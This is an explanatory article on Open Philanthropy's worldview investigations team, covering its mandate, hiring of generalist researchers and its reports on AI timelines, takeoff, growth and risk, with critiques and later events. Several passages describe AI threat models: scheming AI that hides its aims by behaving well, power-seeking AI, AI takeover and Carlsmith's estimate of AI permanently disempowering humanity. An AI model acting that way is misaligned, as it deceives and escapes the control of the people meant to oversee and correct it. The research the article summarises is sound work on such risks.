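# Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations Team as a Workplace for Generalist Researchers

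## What the team was set up to do

The worldview investigations team was a small research group at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. From 2019 to 2025 its members wrote long public reports on when advanced artificial intelligence might arrive, how fast it might progress after that, how much it might change the economy and how dangerous it might be. Few of them were specialists in the subjects they wrote about. Open Philanthropy employed them as generalists who could reason and write across fields, and expected them to learn the economics, neuroscience or computer science they needed for each question.

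### Why a grantmaker needed views on AI

Open Philanthropy grew out of a project that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind the foundation Good Ventures, created with the charity evaluator GiveWell to help give away their fortune. Tuna explained in a conversation with Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, that instead of hiring foundation staff, they set up a separate project whose research other donors could also use. By the time it was renamed Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

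The money went to causes as different as malaria prevention, cage-free campaigns for hens, vaccine research and AI safety. Cause prioritisation means deciding which problems should get money and staff. The organisation compares causes by their importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), their neglectedness (how little money they already attract) and their tractability (the extent to which extra money would help). In some fields, measurement can guide the comparison. A programme against lead poisoning aims to lower lead levels in a population, and its staff can track how much lead turns up in paint and spices along the way. A slight reduction in the probability of a global catastrophe can't be measured in this way, and Coefficient Giving acknowledges that staff rely more on qualitative judgement in such cases.

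Grants on AI risk depend heavily on judgements of this kind. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder who then ran Open Philanthropy, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. His successor as chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), quoted the estimate in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* and thought it had held up well. But in 2016 it was one man's considered opinion, and a great deal of money depended on opinions like it. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky still thought it reasonably likely that more than half of all available capital would go to "long-termist" giving, which tries to improve civilisation's distant future and included the work on AI. The rest would go to "near-termist" causes such as malaria. The organisation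 was holding money in reserve until it had more confidence in how to divide it.

### The mandate

Karnofsky first set out the plan for a team to examine such opinions in the 2018 annual review, *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*. The team was to identify debatable views that played a key role in cause prioritisation, examine the arguments for and against them, and create resources that laid out those arguments as Open Philanthropy saw them. His example was the view that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036, the end of the 20-year period in his own earlier estimate.

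Informed people disagree about whether transformative AI could arrive by 2036, and the case for a large AI budget depends on the answer. In a worldview investigation of this question, a researcher would examine the reasons to expect transformative AI by then and the reasons to doubt it, then write them up so that outsiders could see how the organisation had reached its view and where to object. Karnofsky had not settled on a format. His best guess was in-house write-ups with strong "reasoning transparency", meaning that readers can see what each claim rests on and how confident the author is. Other possibilities were reports by contractors and recorded conversations. He said that changing the organisation's mind, or the minds of people who disagreed with it, would be a major benefit.

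Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined at the start and eventually led the team, recalled a more demanding aim in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, his farewell essay of autumn 2025. He wrote that in an early meeting, the staff pictured a thoughtful reader who did not trust them or their advisers. They wanted that reader to be able to understand their big-picture views on AI, and then either agree or point out the mistake.

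GiveWell publishes its analyses of how much good a charity does for the money, for example by distributing bed nets against malaria. Donors with time can go through the whole calculation, and busier ones can check a few steps to decide how far to trust the rest. Carlsmith's colleagues took this as their model and wanted something similar for AI. They expected that most of their audience would never read so closely, but they thought it was healthy for anyone to be able to, both for their own thinking and for the wider debate.

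The comparison with GiveWell is limited because field trials can test whether nets prevent malaria, but nobody can run a trial on when a technology that does not exist yet will arrive. Carlsmith called the questions "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that no field had an agreed method for answering them. A sceptical reader could check a report's argument, but would have to wait years to check its conclusion. Carlsmith was also recalling a meeting more than six years after it took place, with evident affection for his employer. Still, Karnofsky described the same purpose more plainly at the time, so there is little doubt that outside criticism was part of the plan from the beginning.

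### From 2019 to 2022

The annual reviews are the fullest record of the team's first years. Since the employer wrote them, they are better evidence of what its leaders intended than of how good the work was. But they quote the previous year's goals next to the results, which makes shortfalls hard to hide.

Nick Beckstead led the work at first, with several colleagues, and the Research Analysts Open Philanthropy had just recruited were to make it a major priority. Karnofsky hoped that by 2020 they would have fairly thorough write-ups on one or two key beliefs, not necessarily fit for publication, and a plan to start expanding the team.

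A year later Karnofsky reported that the work had been "significantly more challenging than expected". The team had started on several questions about the risks of advanced AI, but dropped all but one as its estimates of how long each would take went up. The remaining question, on AI timelines, was whether there was a strong case that transformative AI was reasonably likely within the next couple of decades. Three drafts on it were at a late stage, but none was complete. The closest public example of finished work predated the team. It was Luke Muehlhauser's report on moral patienthood, which asks which beings have interests that matter morally. The team had made even less progress on hiring. Tom Davidson was the one new hire for this work, and Karnofsky called it "a very hard area to hire for".

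In the next review, *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky cited the first publications, three public reports related to timelines by Carlsmith, Davidson and their colleague Ajeya Cotra. With these published, the team returned to the subject it had put aside, the risks that transformative AI might pose and what those risks meant for present priorities.

The team also took on an assignment unrelated to AI, because Open Philanthropy wanted to revise some of the values behind its near-termist giving. These included the monetary value of a disability-adjusted life year (one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death) and how far the benefits of economic growth spill over to other people. Grantmakers need such figures to compare, say, a health programme with a policy that raises incomes.

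The assignment does not quite fit with Karnofsky's statement a year earlier that ranking near-termist causes called for "a fundamentally different kind of team", which Berger was already building. Berger and Peter Favaloro, whom Berger had recruited for that other team, wrote the revised framework that came out in 2021. Karnofsky and Berger nonetheless listed it under worldview investigations in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, along with Davidson's report on economic growth, Carlsmith's draft on existential risk from AI and a list of open research questions by Karnofsky. For a while, "worldview investigations" seems to have been the name of a type of work as much as of a fixed group of people. Davidson's report and Carlsmith's draft met the year's goal of at least two more reports on transformative AI.

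The later reviews contain little about the team. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* has no section on worldview investigations, though the team continued, and puts Davidson's new work in a general list of research. That work was two pieces, one on the speed of AI progress and one on the social returns to productivity growth, so at least one of the AI authors also worked on the economic side. Carlsmith's staff page, Open Philanthropy's *Joe Carlsmith*, listed his title as "Senior Research Analyst, Global Catastrophic Risks Worldview Investigations", which places the team in the division that dealt with AI and pandemics. Carlsmith does not say when he went from member to leader of the team.

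### Soon, fast, big and bad

Someone on the team summarized the hypotheses under study as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Carlsmith still liked the summary when he left, and he sorted the main reports under its four parts.

| Part | Question | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI soon | When will transformative AI arrive? | Cotra on "biological anchors"; Carlsmith on the computing power of the human brain; Davidson on "semi-informative priors" |
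| AI fast | How quickly will AI go from doing some important work to doing nearly all of it? | Davidson on takeoff speeds |
| AI big | How much could AI speed up economic growth and change the world? | Davidson on explosive growth; David Roodman on the long-run path of economic output |
| AI bad | Could AI cause a catastrophe? | Carlsmith on power-seeking AI, on scheming AIs and on solving the alignment problem; Cotra on AI takeover; Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, with Rose Hadshar, on AI-enabled coups |

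In these titles, biological anchors are quantities from nature, such as the computation a brain performs, used to estimate how much computing an AI might need. Semi-informative priors are starting probabilities based on general facts, such as how often ambitious research programmes succeed, rather than detailed evidence about AI itself. Power-seeking AI gains or keeps power in ways its makers did not intend, because power helps it reach its goals. A scheming AI hides such aims by behaving well. The alignment problem is how to build AI that does not act on such aims.

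The four parts affect the grantmaker's decision in different ways. If transformative AI is a century off, other causes can reasonably come first. If it is near but will spread slowly, there may be time to correct mistakes. The likely size of the change affects how much is at stake, and the chance of catastrophe affects how much a funder should spend on prevention rather than on, for instance, distributing the gains.

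Carlsmith's list is also the best guide to who belonged. In listing the reports on timelines, takeoff and growth, he explicitly excludes only Roodman from the team. Roodman was not officially working with it, although his growth report came from a similar impulse within the organisation. That leaves Carlsmith, Cotra, Davidson and Finnveden as the principal writers. Beckstead led the team early on. Cotra's job changed over time, and for a period up to 2024 she managed the grants for technical AI safety research. Karnofsky supported the team and popularised its work. His blog series *Most Important Century* used many of its findings to argue that this century could be the most important in human history. Muehlhauser was a forerunner, and in 2021 he published advice on how to conduct worldview investigations.

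Rethink Priorities, a separate research organisation, also has a Worldview Investigations Team, which is not a continuation of Open Philanthropy's. Its members come from philosophy, economics, psychology and other fields, and they work on problems such as how to compare the welfare of different species and how to choose a single allocation of money when moral views conflict.

### The team's end

Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations team wound down in the second half of 2025, according to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum by David Bernard, a Coefficient Giving employee. He said its members left for other jobs and nobody at the top decided to end it. By contrast, he wrote that management had closed the neighbouring group he led, which worked on cause prioritisation for global catastrophic risks, because it never found a useful role. His frankness about his own group makes the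 distinction easier to believe. By his account, the division had little dedicated capacity for pure research left after these changes.

Berger confirmed the departures of Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). He was glad that outside research organisations could now host this kind of work, but felt a growing need for people who could turn it into a grantmaking strategy. In a footnote, he called rebuilding an AI research team "a potential priority for this year".

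The hiring began in June 2026, when Coefficient Giving advertised for senior researchers in *Research Fellow / Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*. One post involved working directly with the heads of the catastrophic-risks division, perhaps with a small team later. The questions in the advertisement are about strategy: which sub-fields to back, how fast to spend, and when to start something new. These are much closer to the grantmaker's daily work than the old mandate was, and the advertisement does not mention the sceptical outside reader. In its forum updates up to autumn 2026, Coefficient Giving announced several senior appointments but no new worldview investigations team, and did not say whether it had filled the research posts.

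## How the team hired, and whom

The best-documented hiring round in the team's history began before the team existed, when Open Philanthropy announced openings for generalist Research Analysts in February 2018. By December it had hired five people. The round shows how Open Philanthropy chose generalists for the whole organisation, as Karnofsky made worldview investigations a priority for the new analysts only afterwards.

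The job was so broad that one reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how it could include reviews of epidemiology, philosophical work on population ethics and checks on grant recipients. Karnofsky replied that it did include all three. Each, he said, required the analyst to give an informative answer, with the right degree of confidence, to a question that affected what Open Philanthropy would do. He expected most new analysts to try both cause prioritisation and grant investigation, then do more of whichever they did best.

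### The 2018 round

Luke Muehlhauser led the recruitment and described it the following March. His team advertised on social media, wrote to university departments and approached promising people directly. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, also published a long podcast interview with Karnofsky the same month, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018).

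The process began with a résumé screen, according to Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (2019). Applicants who passed did three work tests (paid sample tasks) from home and then had an interview, usually remotely. The last stage was a three-month in-person trial. Trialists received a salary, health insurance and help with housing and moving, and those who weren't offered a job received another three months' pay as severance. Muehlhauser had worried that such a demanding process would put good candidates off, but fewer than 1% of applicants explicitly withdrew. That figure doesn't include people who read the advertisement and never applied.

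Twelve people started the trial in September 2018. Nearly all worked on the same large project, an evaluation of the likely impact of Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare programme. Each also did at least one project suited to their likely specialism, and the trial included seminars and a forecasting workshop.

More than 100 applicants had very strong résumés and seemed committed to the organisation's mission. Muehlhauser's team identified 58 as the best performers on the work tests and invited 17 people to the trial. Of the 12 who took part, four got jobs. The team hired a fifth person without a trial because their work tests were outstanding. About one in twelve of the 58 got a job. Muehlhauser doesn't give the total number of applications, so the overall acceptance rate can't be calculated.

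He did record how the strongest candidates had found the job:

| Group | People | Came through several sources in existing networks | Might not have applied without encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the work tests | 58 | 90% | 26% |
| Invited to the trial | 17 | At least 10 | 7 |
| Hired | 5 | At least 2 | 3 |

None of the 58 came from "cold" outreach to people with no previous connection. The last column is less certain than it looks, because Muehlhauser counted anyone he thought had at least a 25% chance of not applying without encouragement from staff.

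The share who needed encouragement rose at each stage, from about a quarter of the 58 to three of the five hires. Perhaps good generalists often don't see themselves as candidates for a job like this. But staff presumably encouraged people they already had some reason to think were able, and such people would tend to do well anyway. Five hires are too few to tell these explanations apart, since one different decision would have changed the final share by 20 percentage points. It's also impossible to tell from this round whether the process chose the right people, because nobody saw how the rejected candidates would have done in the job. Muehlhauser suspected that several of them could excel at Open Philanthropy later.

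Relying on existing networks made the applicants less diverse than Muehlhauser wanted, although staff graded work tests without knowing whose they were and made a particular effort to reach people from underrepresented backgrounds. About 40% of all applicants, and 30% of the 58, would have needed a visa to work in the United States, which Open Philanthropy found fairly difficult to arrange in 2018.

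### Why selection was hard

Muehlhauser concluded mainly that talent was plentiful and that Open Philanthropy was bad at assessing and using it. Much of the work was new to the organisation. His two examples were judging how past grants had performed and investigating the key premises behind its choice of causes. The second is close to a definition of worldview investigations. Staff were still working out what such a job should involve, so they could not describe it precisely to candidates, and had no finished examples to show them.

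Some of the work tests came from GiveWell, which had refined them over years and knew what a good answer looked like. Muehlhauser thought these were fair and reliable but not very close to the job. His team also wrote a new test that simulated the evaluation of a possible grant. It was more relevant, but he thought it might have given an unfair advantage to people who already knew certain ideas. The team had foreseen this but ran out of time to develop anything better. This matters for the figures on networks, because people in Open Philanthropy's circles were more likely to know those ideas. Some of their success on the tests may reflect this familiarity rather than greater ability.

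Even during the trial, the staff usually had no good sense of a person's fit until about two months in. Muehlhauser doubted that they could shorten this to less than four to six weeks, even with the improvements he had in mind.

The trialists told Muehlhauser that the programme was more stressful than he had realised. They had little guidance and no example of finished work, and they were unsure how staff would judge each project. He accepted the criticism and decided against another trial on that scale in the near future. Open Philanthropy would instead try out far fewer people each year and fit each trial to the person. He expected that proper training materials and examples could take years to complete.

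The next round was smaller, and Open Philanthropy did not advertise it publicly. The only hire was Tom Davidson, who started as a Research Analyst in January 2020. Karnofsky's description of the work helps explain why he found it so hard to hire for. An analyst had to learn several large bodies of research, knowing they would never be truly expert in any of them, seek criticism from specialists, and keep deciding which parts of a question deserved thorough study.

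Open Philanthropy had more than 100 impressive applicants in one year but could find only one person in the next. Muehlhauser had never complained of a lack of clever people, but the organisation wanted analysts who could do an undefined job almost at once, because it did not yet have the means to train the others.

### Philosophers and others

Four Research Analysts appear in the staff announcement by Levine (2019), in *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research*, and their starting dates match the 2018 round. (He does not say who the fifth hire was.) Three of them had studied philosophy:

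- Joe Carlsmith had degrees in it from Yale and Oxford and had been a doctoral student at New York University.
- Bastian Stern had an Oxford doctorate in philosophy and had then analysed European shares for J.P. Morgan.
- Jacob Trefethen had a Cambridge philosophy degree and had co-founded a video app that Snapchat bought.
- Kathleen Finlinson, the exception, had degrees in piano performance and mathematics and came from a doctoral programme in applied mathematics.

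Their first projects were as varied as the team had promised in its advertisement. Carlsmith studied how fast the abilities of leading AI systems would improve, and Finlinson compared the history of computer hardware prices with progress in AI. Stern looked into whether humans could ever settle other star systems, which had some bearing on long-termist giving. Trefethen tried to estimate the social value of innovation.

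Of these four, only Carlsmith became one of the team's principal writers. Ajeya Cotra had arrived well before the round; Cotra (2021) told forum readers in *AMA* that she joined Open Philanthropy in the summer of 2016. She had studied computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where she helped run the effective altruism student group and taught a student-run course on the subject. Davidson had a master's degree in physics and philosophy from Oxford. According to Open Philanthropy's notice introducing him, he had taught science at a British comprehensive school and worked as a data scientist for an education technology company. Lukas Finnveden had a computer science degree from KTH, a technical university in Stockholm. His profile, Forethought's *Lukas Finnveden*, also lists a period as a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied humanity's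 long-term prospects.

The description of the team as a group of philosophers is only partly right. The four principal writers were a philosopher, a person with a joint degree in physics and philosophy, and two computer scientists. The description fits the leaders better. Nick Beckstead, who ran the work at first, has a doctorate in philosophy from Rutgers, according to his *About Me* page, and Carlsmith completed one at Oxford after joining the staff.

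Links to effective altruism and its research institutes were at least as common as philosophy degrees. Beckstead, Carlsmith and Finnveden had all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Cotra had been a student organiser. Davidson's short staff biography mentions no such link, but it could easily have left one out. Judging by the degrees in their biographies, none of the four writers had formal training in economics or neuroscience, the fields that Davidson's report on growth and Carlsmith's report on the brain drew on.

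### Later rounds

Open Philanthropy grew quickly after 2020, but its public recruitment did not include this team. Karnofsky and Berger reported 27 more full-time staff in their review of 2021 and planned to hire over 30 people in 2022. When Open Philanthropy announced these plans on the forum, it had openings in operations, recruiting and farm animal welfare, with more to follow. It had also made the hiring process less demanding. Most roles now required a screening task of about two hours and a second test of five to eight hours, although research posts were likely to need longer tests. Berger reported another 38 hires in his review of 2022. The posts open when he published it included a lawyer and a research analyst for biosecurity, but none in worldview investigations.

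The largest opportunity for outsiders came in autumn 2023, when Open Philanthropy's global catastrophic risks division advertised more than 20 posts at once. The posts were in AI governance, technical AI safety, biosecurity, capacity building (helping people into careers in these fields) and cause prioritisation. None were on the worldview investigations team, which Open Philanthropy described on the job page only as a "long-running" unit that took on speculative, high-level questions and occasionally worked with the cause prioritisation team.

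The closest option for a generalist researcher was a research fellowship on the cause prioritisation team. The fellow would look for new areas to fund, compare existing programmes and help senior staff decide how fast to spend. Candidates needed strong quantitative skills and familiarity with at least one of the division's main fields. The pay was about $144,000 a year, including a retirement contribution.

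David Bernard, who later led that team, was hired through this round. In *Paths to Open Philanthropy* (2025), a collection of staff stories, he recalled that the organisation had already rejected him for three other jobs. He had been one of the final three candidates for one of them, in forecasting, and because he had done those tests and interviews so recently, he received an offer shortly after applying again. His case supports Muehlhauser's suspicion that a rejected candidate might still suit the organisation, though it is only one case, and from a different team.

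Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), about that year's hiring round, gives a different picture of networks from Muehlhauser's. A staff member wrote that only a minority of hires applied through referrals or active networking, but said they had no specific data. Both accounts may be true, since a person can hear about a job from several acquaintances and still apply without a referral. Eli Rose, who worked on capacity building, added that in his own team's rounds, losing the top one to three candidates would often have meant hiring no one. He guessed that the organisation's hiring standard had been somewhat too high.

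The Worldview Investigations team may have recruited privately. Cotra did so in early 2023 for her technical AI safety team, and the AI governance team also ran non-public rounds. Finnveden was not among the new staff Karnofsky named in the 2020 review, so he probably joined later. Open Philanthropy did not describe in its reviews how he was hired.

### Advice to applicants

Muehlhauser ended his account of the 2018 round with suggestions for people who wanted a similar job in future. He advised them to practise explaining their thinking on complicated topics clearly, briefly and with reasoning transparency, and to publish the results so that readers could respond. He also advised them to learn to judge published evidence critically and to know the basics of statistics, microeconomics and cost-benefit analysis. He recommended Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a few plausible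 numbers, and calibration training, in which people practise matching their confidence to how often they are right. These were his personal ideas, and he did not promise that they would be worth the time.

Karnofsky's advice to applicants in 2018 had relied more on personal connections. He too suggested writing in public, such as on a blog, but he also told people to accomplish impressive things and to get to know others in effective altruism, so that someone could give them a meaningful referral. This advice was realistic given where that year's best performers came from, but it was not very encouraging for anyone outside those circles.

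Cotra had doubts about deliberate practice, at least for herself. She agreed that general reasoning mattered more than factual knowledge in her field, because facts about AI took a lot of work to collect and were soon out of date. But she did little calibration training or similar exercises, and thought nearly all her improvement had come from working on actual projects.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, she urged people whom Open Philanthropy had rejected to try the research on their own. The team's recent reports listed many open questions, and she knew of people who had already taken up some of them. Good work on one might attract the attention of Open Philanthropy or a similar institute, and it would also let people find out whether they enjoyed this kind of research. Unlike the work tests, independent research came with no guarantee of pay.

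## The main reports, the objections to them and their forecasts against events

The team wrote for readers who might disagree, and many did. Critics examined the premises and spreadsheets, and much of their attention went to the reports by Cotra, Carlsmith, Davidson and Roodman. Some of the estimates can now be checked against six years of AI progress.

### Cotra on biological anchors

Cotra asked in what year a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI system whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) invited comments from an online forum but asked readers not to pass the graphics around, because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view" and she thought there might be errors.

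The first half of the calculation is an estimate of how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated the computation needed to match it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, summarised her six estimates in a 2022 guide to the report. They are measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

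| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learning tasks of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network learning tasks of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
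| Neural network, long horizon | The same network learning tasks of weeks to years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six anchors were far too low. For the neural network anchors, she multiplied the computation a brain does in a second by the number of seconds of experience the network would need. The amount of experience depends on the "horizon", which is roughly how long it takes to find out whether a change to the network has helped. She considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty.

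The second half estimates when anyone could afford it. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. These assumptions gave a probability of about 8% that someone could afford it by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

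Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, thought the whole approach was mistaken. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) compared Cotra's report with a 1988 prediction by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated the brain's computing power and concluded that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Moravec was nearly right about when computers would become that powerful, but the AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argued that the date also depends on how much researchers know about building minds and how much computation they need at each level of knowledge, neither of which can be read off a graph. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AI from the year in which computers could draw 20 watts. He thought brains and AI systems differed as much in how they used computation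 as in how they used power.

That December, Karnofsky replied that the report was better for setting a rough upper limit than for naming a year. He argued that if a brute-force method became affordable around 2050, somebody would probably have used it, or something cheaper, by then. A new kind of AI would therefore make Cotra's date too late, but would not make the exercise worthless. Yudkowsky doubted that the brute-force method would work at all, and suspected that scaled-up language models would stall not far above GPT-3. Jennifer Lin, who won a prize for her critique, also questioned whether the architectures of 2022 would scale to general intelligence.

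Events have favoured Cotra on this point. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander concluded that progress since 2020 had come mainly from more computation, used more efficiently. Her predicted date has held up much less well. Cotra's figures implied that "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that compounds to a 140,000-fold increase instead of a 600-fold one.

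Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of by about 30%. Cotra had written that she had done "very little research" on this input and spent less time on it than on the other main ones. Her main source was a study of image recognition, and she assumed slower progress than the study had found. Good reasoning transparency let readers see the weak point, and at least one critic, the blogger nostalgebraist, identified it long before the forecast could be checked against events. But Cotra did not widen her forecast enough to account for it. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, noted that she had used single values for such inputs instead of ranges, which made the result overconfident.

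By August 2022, Cotra had moved her own median to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. She did so mainly because she had decided that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough to transform the world, since it could then speed up its own development, and that this was easier than automating all of science.

### Carlsmith on power-seeking AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He focused on systems that outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. He broke the argument for the risk into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

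| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
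| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%.

Open Philanthropy published a set of outside reviews, and the reviewers disagreed widely about the risk. The philosopher David Thorstad put it well below one in a million, while Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, put it at 77% or more. Soares also objected to the structure of the argument. Yudkowsky (2025) repeated this objection more harshly in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, calling the report a "blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy".

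The objection is that splitting a claim into many steps lowers the final probability. People rarely give any step a probability close to 100%, and six steps at 90% each multiply to 53%. Each step's probability should assume that the earlier steps have happened, which people find hard to imagine fully. Someone who assumes that AI systems have already sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage should perhaps be very pessimistic about what comes next. A catastrophe might also happen in a way that the six premises leave out.

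Small changes in the middle of the list have a large effect. Raising the third, fourth and fifth probabilities to 60%, 80% and 60% brings the total to 14%, although none of the new figures looks extreme. Carlsmith's use of conditional probabilities answers part of the objection in principle, but he may still not have imagined each condition vividly enough. Soares reached a very high number with the same kind of breakdown, so the method does not force a low one. The breakdown also shows where people disagree, which a single overall estimate would not.

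The evidence available by late 2026 bears mostly on Carlsmith's first two premises. Wiblin (2026) reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that AI agents often completed software tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion in May. Such systems are clearly on the way, and companies have strong incentives to build them. But raising both premises to 95% and leaving the others unchanged would bring Carlsmith's total to only about 9%. The remaining disagreement is about whether developers can control the systems' goals and whether people could correct a failure in time. Events have not settled either question.

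### Davidson on takeoff speeds

People have a better chance of correcting failures if AI improves slowly. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson estimated the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them.

He began with a figure like Cotra's for the computation needed to train AI that could do every task, with a central value of 10^36 FLOP using 2020 algorithms. He then estimated that AI able to do 20% of tasks would need about 10,000 times less. Takeoff is the time it takes to cross this gap, which would be about seven years if effective compute grew steadily at 3.6-fold a year.

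In Davidson's model, AI that can do some tasks attracts investment, which pays for more chips and research. The AI also does part of the research on chips and algorithms, so each improvement helps produce the next. Tasks that still need human work slow this down, and a separate setting controls by how much. Davidson's median estimate for the length of the whole takeoff was about three years, and he gave about a one-in-four chance that it would take less than a year. The model's median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043.

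More computation may not unlock the remaining tasks in a fairly smooth order. As evidence, Wiblin describes how models perform on software tasks at the difficulty where they succeed half the time. They complete roughly a third of the tasks on every attempt, a third on some attempts and a third never. Software tasks also tend to be clearly specified and easy to check. He thinks the messier parts of AI research could lag many years behind the programming, which would prolong the end of the takeoff.

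In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said, as people who expect fast change usually do, that bottlenecks may well lower the peak speed, but that the particular ones she looks at don't seem severe enough to keep progress near its present rate. Critics reply that there will always be obstacles nobody thought to list. Davidson could include a general drag on progress in his model, but he had no observations to measure it with.

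As with Cotra's report, the growth inputs were too low. In 2025, John Crox checked Davidson's assumptions against data from Epoch AI, reran the model with newer figures and got 2030 instead of 2043. At the 10.7-fold annual growth that Alexander cites, crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take about four years even without help from AI. The predicted length of the takeoff remains untested, partly because nobody can say with confidence when to start measuring it. Anthropic says Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, but that isn't the same as doing 20% of all cognitive work by value.

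### Roodman on long-run growth

Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's who was not on the team, looked for a similar feedback loop in economic history. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he fitted a model of random growth to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE.

Roodman allowed the growth rate of output to depend on the size of the economy. Without random shocks, output *Y* changes at the rate *sY*^(1+*B*), where *s* and *B* are constants estimated from the data. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential and output doubles at regular intervals. If *B* is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. For example, if *B* is 1 and the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, and all the doublings fit into 200 years. The full model adds random shocks at every moment, so it produces a range of possible futures. The median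 date of runaway growth was 2047.

Roodman took the projection of infinite output as a sign that the long-run system is unstable and could collapse as well as take off. He did not mean it as a literal forecast, since output can't be infinite on a finite planet. The model also fit some periods poorly, as growth was faster during the Industrial Revolution than earlier data would have suggested and has been slower in recent decades.

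The main reason for doubt is that figures for ancient output are rough reconstructions. Without them, what remains is mostly about 150 years of growth near 2% a year in the leading economies. Electricity, television and computers all arrived in that period without a visible jump in growth, so economists expect AI to keep growth going at best. Cotra summarised this view in the 80,000 Hours interview.

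Defenders of the long view rely more on the mechanism behind past growth than on the curve fitted to it. For most of history, more people produced more ideas, which produced more food and then more people. This loop weakened as families grew richer and had fewer children. AI systems and robots that could build more of themselves might restore it, and would not face the limits that hold human-driven growth at 2%. Events through late 2026 do not show which view is right. World output has not taken off, but Roodman's median date is still more than 20 years away.

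### What events have tested

So far, the inputs to these reports can be checked against events much better than their conclusions can. Cotra and Davidson underestimated growth in computation and algorithms, which is measurable. Transformative AI, a takeover and runaway growth have not happened, so the headline dates cannot yet be judged. Many forecasters now consider 2050 far too late, but some do not. One reader commenting on Yudkowsky's 2025 post pointed out that Cotra's definition required the world economy to grow about ten times as fast as it does now, and said that his own median under that definition was still around 2045.

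Cotra has since made forecasts that can be checked within a year. In December 2024 she predicted that the leading AI companies' annualised revenue would reach about $17 billion by the end of 2025. It reached $30.5 billion, although her starting figure may have been too low. She overestimated scores on most of the technical benchmarks. She then registered predictions for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and scored several of them there in August (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

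| Prediction for the end of 2026 | Her probability | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the hardest problem in the year's International Mathematical Olympiad | about 80% | Achieved, with perfect scores from several systems |
| Play a game such as Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | about 80% | Achieved |
| Organise a child's birthday party | about 80% | Unclear |
| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics journal | about 20% | Achieved "in spirit", though AI writing was still weak |
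| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | about 20% | Far from achieved |

Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted in January. Her software forecast proved too low even sooner. She had expected that by the end of the year, the best AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 24 hours. In February, METR, the evaluation group where she now works, put the figure at about 12 hours, though this was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she raised her year-end guess to over 100 hours.

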